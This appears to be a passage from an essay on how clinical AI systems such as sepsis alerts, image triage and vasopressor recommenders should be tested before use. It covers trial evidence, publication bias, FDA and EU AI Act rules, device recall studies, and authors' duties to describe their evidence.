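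Trials of treatment advice are less common, and most concern simpler decisions than how to treat sepsis. AI systems for insulin dosing and for monitoring blood pressure during surgery have increased the time patients spend within target ranges. Frequent glucose readings soon show whether an insulin dose was too high, but a policy for fluids and vasopressors has no equally simple target. Trials of these other systems can't show whether sepsis policies built from old records would help patients.

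### Most published trials are positive

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials, published from 2018 to November 2023, in which AI influenced the care of real patients. The main result was favourable in 70 of them (81%). Significant improvement was found in 65 of those trials, and the other five found that if the AI was worse than the alternative, the difference was within an acceptable margin.

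In 46 of the 86 trials, the main outcome was a measure of diagnostic performance, such as the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp, rather than a measure of patients' health. Colonoscopy and related fields accounted for 37 trials, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of those. Most of the 86 trials took place at a single centre, and the median number of patients was 359. A trial of that size can detect a large change in how often doctors find polyps, but it is too small to detect a realistic change in death rates.

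AI didn't reliably save time either. Of the 52 trials that measured time, 18 found that the work went faster with AI and 13 found that it went slower.

Unpublished trials may make the 81% figure misleading. If researchers ran 200 trials and half succeeded, but they published 70 of the successes and only 16 of the failures, the published trials would show the same 81% success rate that Han and colleagues found. They cite a 2023 review of 627 registered AI trials, only nine of which could be readily matched to a publication. Many of the others were probably still under way, so this doesn't show that researchers hid hundreds of failures. But it does mean that nobody can calculate the true success rate from the published trials.

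Selective reporting can also make a failed trial look successful. Han and colleagues found that 8 of the 16 trials with an unfavourable main result reported a significant improvement in a secondary outcome. Some of those improvements may be real, but researchers who measure many outcomes will usually find a few that look good by chance. Registration helps readers notice this by letting them compare the paper with the original plan. The TRICORDER researchers named their two main outcomes in advance, so readers can tell that the higher rate of diagnosis among examined patients wasn't one of them.

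Newer reviews still find little evidence about survival. The trial by Lin and colleagues was the only randomised trial in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) to report fewer deaths as its main result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks but hasn't improved open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis is weaker because it depends only on the 2024 trial of GPT-4 described earlier, and physicians in a newer trial did better with AI than with conventional resources.

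## Using a system on patients before it has been tested prospectively

Hospitals often adopt AI systems without waiting for trials like these, as many did with the first Epic Sepsis Model. Whether a hospital should do this depends on how much the system's errors could harm patients and what benefits they could miss during the wait.

### The case against early use

Patients bear unmeasured risks without the protections of research. If a hospital tests the hypothetical sepsis alert by turning it on in a random half of its wards, an ethics board will usually have to approve the plan, and the researchers will have to watch for harm. If the hospital instead turns the alert on everywhere because it trusts the vendor, it can usually treat the decision as an ordinary purchase. Twice as many patients then get the untested alert, and nobody has agreed on what result would make the hospital turn it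 off.

Patients in ordinary care have some protection, because they can sue over negligent treatment and hospitals investigate serious incidents. But these safeguards work best for mistakes that someone can recognize in a single patient. The alert wrongly flags 95 of every 1,000 patients, and if doctors give some of them antibiotics they don't need, each prescription will look like reasonable caution. To detect the harm, someone has to compare how many antibiotics doctors prescribe on wards with and without the alert.

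Without a comparison, a hospital can't tell whether a system benefited patients. The AI stethoscope in TRICORDER, for example, would have looked like a success without the trial's comparison group. Early adoption can also make a later trial harder to run. Clinicians who rely on a system may refuse to work without it, and a vendor with hundreds of customers has little reason to pay for a trial that might produce unfavorable results. A hospital can avoid much of this by introducing the system as a stepped-wedge trial, so these problems count more against careless adoption than against early adoption.

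Errors may also fall on groups who are poorly represented in the records. Suppose an alert catches 81% of sepsis cases in most patients but only 40% in a group that accounts for 2% of cases in the archive. Its overall sensitivity is still about 80%, which hides the problem. In a hospital that serves this group almost exclusively, the alert would miss most cases. A prospective trial at the hospital that supplied the archive could easily miss the problem too, because it would enroll the same mix of patients. The remedy is to test the system where people will use it and to report results for each group.

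### The case for early use

If a system works, some patients will die during the wait for testing whom it would have saved. Lin and colleagues' best estimate was that their ECG warning prevented about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. If that is right, a hospital that treats 10,000 similar patients a year would have about 70 more deaths for each year it waits to use the warning.

But nobody knows beforehand whether a system works, so the calculation has to include those that don't. A new system might have a 30% chance of preventing 10 deaths a year at a hospital, a 60% chance of making no difference and a 10% chance of causing 10 deaths a year. Using it at once would prevent an average of 2 deaths a year (0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). If the hospital ran a two-year trial first and the result was correct, the hospital could then adopt the system only if it prevented deaths, which would raise the average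 to 3 a year from then on.

| Strategy | Average deaths prevented if the system lasts 10 years | If it lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Use it at once and never test it | 20 | 6 |
| Randomise half the patients for two years, then adopt it only if it works | 26 | 5 |
| Use it on nobody until a two-year trial elsewhere ends | 24 | 3 |

The trial is the best choice for a system that will last ten years, even though some patients wait, but immediate use is slightly better for one that the developer will replace after three. This is the strongest form of the argument from delay, and it applies to a field in which models change quickly. It also depends on the example's guesses about benefit and harm. If harm were as likely as benefit, immediate use would prevent no deaths on average. The example favors trials in one respect, since a single hospital could rarely measure an effect on deaths within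 two years.

Supporters also argue that software should not need better evidence than the practice it replaces, because present care is imperfect and often untested. Doctors disagree about when to start vasopressors in sepsis, for example, and many learned their habits from colleagues rather than from trials. However, doctors' habits vary, so a bad one harms fewer patients than a flaw in a widely sold system, which can push care in the same wrong direction in hundreds of hospitals. Another reason for caution is that untested treatments have done harm before. Doctors used to give encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs did suppress them, but a large randomised trial that began in the 1980s found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

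Some tools carry so little risk that a long trial would waste money, but the risk depends on what staff will do with the output. A prediction that a patient will miss an appointment is harmless if a clerk sends a reminder, but riskier if the clerk gives the appointment to someone else.

Finally, hospitals can learn from use, as Google's team did in Thailand. They don't have to skip testing to do so, because early live studies can be small and quick. MedTech Dive describes one at Duke University, where cardiologists used an algorithm that detects worsening heart failure and noted whether they agreed with it. The team had already validated the algorithm on old records, but learned from the live study that they needed to improve its user interface. A study like this is a realistic alternative to both a five-year trial and no test.

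### Matching the evidence to the risk

A sensible policy would require more evidence when an error could do more harm, when the system makes more of the decision, and when people are less likely to notice and undo an error in time. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, already grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output drives care. Reversibility should be considered separately, because a nurse can correct a slightly wrong insulin dose after the next glucose reading, while an unnecessary operation is permanent.

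| | Scheduling tool | Image triage tool | Vasopressor recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely serious error | A patient waits longer or loses a slot | A dangerous finding waits in the queue | A patient gets too much or too little of a powerful drug |
| Role in the decision | May book without a person checking | Changes the order in which radiologists read | Recommends a dose to a doctor under time pressure |
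| Can staff undo the error? | Usually | Depends on the disease | Often not |
| Evidence before routine use | Test on local records and a short silent trial | Independent external validation, a local silent trial and an early live study | All of these and a randomised trial |

Suppose a clinic's scheduling tool predicts who will miss an appointment, and the clinic double-books those slots. When both patients come, they wait. People with unreliable transport or inflexible jobs miss more appointments, so they would be double-booked more often. The clinic should therefore compare waiting times between groups after it starts using the tool. It can start safely without a randomised trial, though randomising reminders is so easy that it might as well. The requirements should be stricter if the tool schedules chemotherapy, since losing a slot could do lasting harm.

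An image triage tool moves some patients forward by moving others back. In Greater Manchester, the chosen setting prioritised 22% of chest X-rays. If X-rays wait an average of three days and radiologists read the prioritised ones at once, the others wait about 3.8 days (3 ÷ 0.78), because radiologists aren't working any faster. About 4% of the known cancers in the older X-rays would have gone into the slower queue. An extra 20 hours or so makes little difference to most patients with lung cancer, but it could be fatal for a patient with bleeding in the brain, so a hospital should want much stronger evidence before letting similar software sort emergency scans. It should want a randomised trial before letting software dismiss images that no radiologist will read.

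Hospitals that buy such tools also need tests that the vendor doesn't control. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes an American comparison of seven systems for diabetic eye screening. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, worse than the vendors had reported. The vendors had asked the researchers not to name the products, so a clinic couldn't tell from the paper whether it owned the worst one. Cleland and colleagues want researchers to set the required performance in advance, use images that no vendor has trained on, and include only companies that agree to have their results published by name. A comparison for the English diabetic eye screening programme has since named the vendors.

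A hospital should give very little weight to a vasopressor recommender's good score on old records, since the estimate may depend on a handful of patients. In the silent trial, experienced doctors could review the cases where the system's recommendations differed most from the treatment given. In the early live study, the hospital could limit doses to the range that clinicians already use and ask a second clinician to approve each change. A randomised trial should then count deaths and the known harms of these drugs, such as loss of blood flow to the fingers or bowel.

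Such a trial would be expensive, because ruling out even a moderate increase in deaths takes thousands of patients. Developers could fairly object that this standard will keep some good systems out of intensive care. They could reduce the cost by testing advice on a single decision, such as when to start the drug, or by sharing a trial across many hospitals. In the meantime, patients will still be treated, because doctors already choose these doses.

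The case for using a system before it has been tested prospectively is stronger where patients have little other care. In the Thai clinics, where patients could wait weeks for a specialist's reading, a system that makes more mistakes than a specialist might still save more people's sight than waiting would. Even there, an early live study should come before wider use.

### What American regulators accept

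Regulators often accept less evidence than this. Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process doesn't require prospective testing on people.

Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, Gail Henderson and colleagues examined the published evidence for 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022. Daniels (2024), in *Almost half of FDA-approved AI medical devices*, reports these counts:

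| Strongest published clinical test | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 226 | 43% |
| Retrospective | 144 | 28% |
| Prospective but not randomised | 126 | 24% |
| Randomised trial | 22 | 4% |

The figures leave three devices unaccounted for. In total, 148 devices had some kind of prospective test. The full headline of the press release goes too far in saying that almost half the devices "are not trained on real patient data". The researchers looked for published tests, not training data, and a company may have run tests that it didn't publish. The law also didn't require tests for many of the devices. But the number of prospective tests may overstate how well the devices were tested. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that a study could count as prospective if a doctor used an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

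Some software avoids FDA review altogether. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of them:

- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
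- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on it.

The image triage tool fails the first condition, even if radiologists check its work. The vasopressor recommender would almost certainly fail the fourth, because the FDA thinks clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It would also fail the first if it used continuous readings from a bedside monitor. The scheduling tool is usually outside the FDA's authority because the same law separately excludes administrative software, including software for appointments.

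The boundary is less clear for other tools. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that makes only one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A developer could therefore sell such a tool without showing the FDA that its recommendations are any good. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate" or explained when a decision is time-critical, and that the guidance doesn't directly address AI. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, gives a response within 24 hours as an example of an immediate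 response.

Under the fourth condition, the clinician using the software takes the place of regulatory review. The FDA recognizes that this is a weak safeguard, because it treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions. Cooley criticizes the agency for supporting that concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. The citation is thin, but the FDA could have cited newer experiments with radiologists and physicians, which support the concern better. The agency also recommends that developers tell clinicians how they validated the software and which patients the data represent. A busy doctor is then supposed to make a judgment that the FDA would help make if the software were regulated as a device.

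According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on January 7, 2026. The decision support guidance the agency issued on January 29 still lists that document among its existing policies.

### Do untested devices cause more trouble?

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) after adjusting for company type, clearance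 period and medical specialty. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

The link may not be causal. Companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways, and widely sold devices give users more chances to find faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study provides no evidence that prospective tests prevent more recalls than retrospective ones. Among recalled devices, those validated retrospectively averaged 1.9 recalls and those validated prospectively averaged 2.0, compared with 3.4 for those with neither type of validation.

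In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) later reported a weaker link. They counted 43 recalls among 903 devices. Devices with no information on clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. They conclude that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall", which is too confident for an interval that wide. Devices that people had used incorrectly had about 3.3 times the recall rate of others, though that interval also just includes no difference. If the difference is real, it supports early live studies, because researchers can't find errors of use in old records. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they aren't independent evidence.

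Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a device helps patients, because a manufacturer has no reason to recall one that works exactly as described but helps nobody.

### The timetable in Europe

In the EU, manufacturers must already carry out a clinical evaluation of a medical device, and the AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The added obligations cover data quality, risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, but they do not require manufacturers to show in a trial that patients do better.

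For medical devices, these obligations were due to begin on August 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them to August 2, 2028. Devices already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A manufacturer that launches a device in July 2028 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid the new obligations for years.

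The amended law also narrows what counts as a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used only for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health. The narrower definition would usually exclude a scheduling feature inside a medical device but would not exclude an image triage tool.

The 2028 date still stands, but the rules may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating these products mainly under the medical device rules, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full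 Parliament would vote in December.

### What monitoring can replace

Hospitals and regulators sometimes treat monitoring after deployment as a substitute for evidence beforehand. That can work for low-risk tools such as scheduling software, because a clinic will soon notice if the software stops working and can rebook patients. Monitoring can also reveal problems that a trial would miss, such as harms too rare to appear among a few thousand patients or a loss of accuracy after staff change how they fill in a form.

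Monitoring deaths after a system is introduced can easily miss moderate harm. Suppose an intensive care unit treats 500 patients with sepsis a year and 20% of them die. Chance alone would usually make the yearly number of deaths vary between about 83 and 117. If a flawed system for recommending vasopressors raised mortality to 23%, the unit would expect 115 deaths, so 15 more people a year could die without the total looking unusual. Tracking the system's accuracy wouldn't solve this, because accuracy can rise when a model harms patients and fall when it helps them. To learn whether the system benefits patients, the unit needs a comparison group, which means running a trial.

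Hospitals also have little experience to guide them. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 suitable studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and the live evidence came mostly from radiology and rich countries. They found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals linked it to corrective action. Tracking a system's accuracy does little good if nobody has the authority to turn it off. The search left out regulators' databases and hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed some monitoring.

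Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Unlike open-ended permission, this would give companies a reason to finish their studies. It would work for the image triage tool, since a hospital could go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival if the clearance expired. It would work less well for the vasopressor recommender, because patients would still bear the risk while the company collected the data.

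### What authors owe their readers

Researchers who publish a model don't decide whether a hospital uses it, and they can't foresee every problem in a particular clinic, such as slow uploads. If they state clearly that nobody has tested the model on live patients and a hospital uses it anyway, the hospital bears most of the blame for any harm that results.

Researchers can foresee how readers will understand their numbers. Since the AI Clinician study, anyone who reports a lower death rate under a sepsis treatment policy knows that others may repeat the figure without its qualifications. Xu and colleagues could also foresee clinical use, because their ethics statement describes it.

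Authors should therefore describe their evidence in the parts of a paper that people read. Xu and colleagues should have put their warning about clinical utility beside their estimated death rates instead of in an appendix. The abstract should make clear that the results come from past records. For a treatment policy, authors should report the effective sample size and the score of a policy that treats nobody, since both can expose a misleading result. For a prediction model, they should report how many alerts are false at a realistic prevalence, and whether the predictions came before clinicians began to act. They should also name the groups with too few patients to test.

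Authors already know how they tested the model and can describe it in a few sentences. Some will object that this adds to the boilerplate, as the compulsory statements at NeurIPS did, but authors usually produce boilerplate when asked to speculate about society.

A single sentence about ethics approval is enough for some studies. Lee and colleagues write that their recall study did not require board oversight or informed consent under the Common Rule because it used public data. They make no claims about safety and don't need to, since they aren't offering anyone a system to use. Authors who present a treatment policy can begin with a similar sentence, but they also have to consider the patients who might be treated under it.

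The statement in *medDreamer* needs only modest changes. Xu and colleagues could keep their sentence about the absence of live patient data and delete the claim about "the highest level of transparency and safety", which no test on records could support. They could also replace the promise that clinicians will make the final decision with an admission that nobody has studied how clinicians respond. A statement for a system of this kind might read:

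> We developed and tested this system on de-identified records of past patients, under the archive's data use agreement. Our ethics board determined that the study needed no further review. The study did not affect anyone's care, so the outcomes we report for the system's recommendations are estimates. They depend mainly on [number] patients and may be wrong if doctors acted on information that the records lack. Our data include too few patients from [groups] to show how the system would perform for them. We have not studied how clinicians would respond to its advice. Nobody should use it to guide treatment until a silent trial, an early live study and a randomised trial have supported its use.

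Developers of a prediction model could replace the sentences about estimated outcomes with the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value in the population where they expect it to be used. For a low-risk tool, they could make the requirement in the last sentence less demanding.
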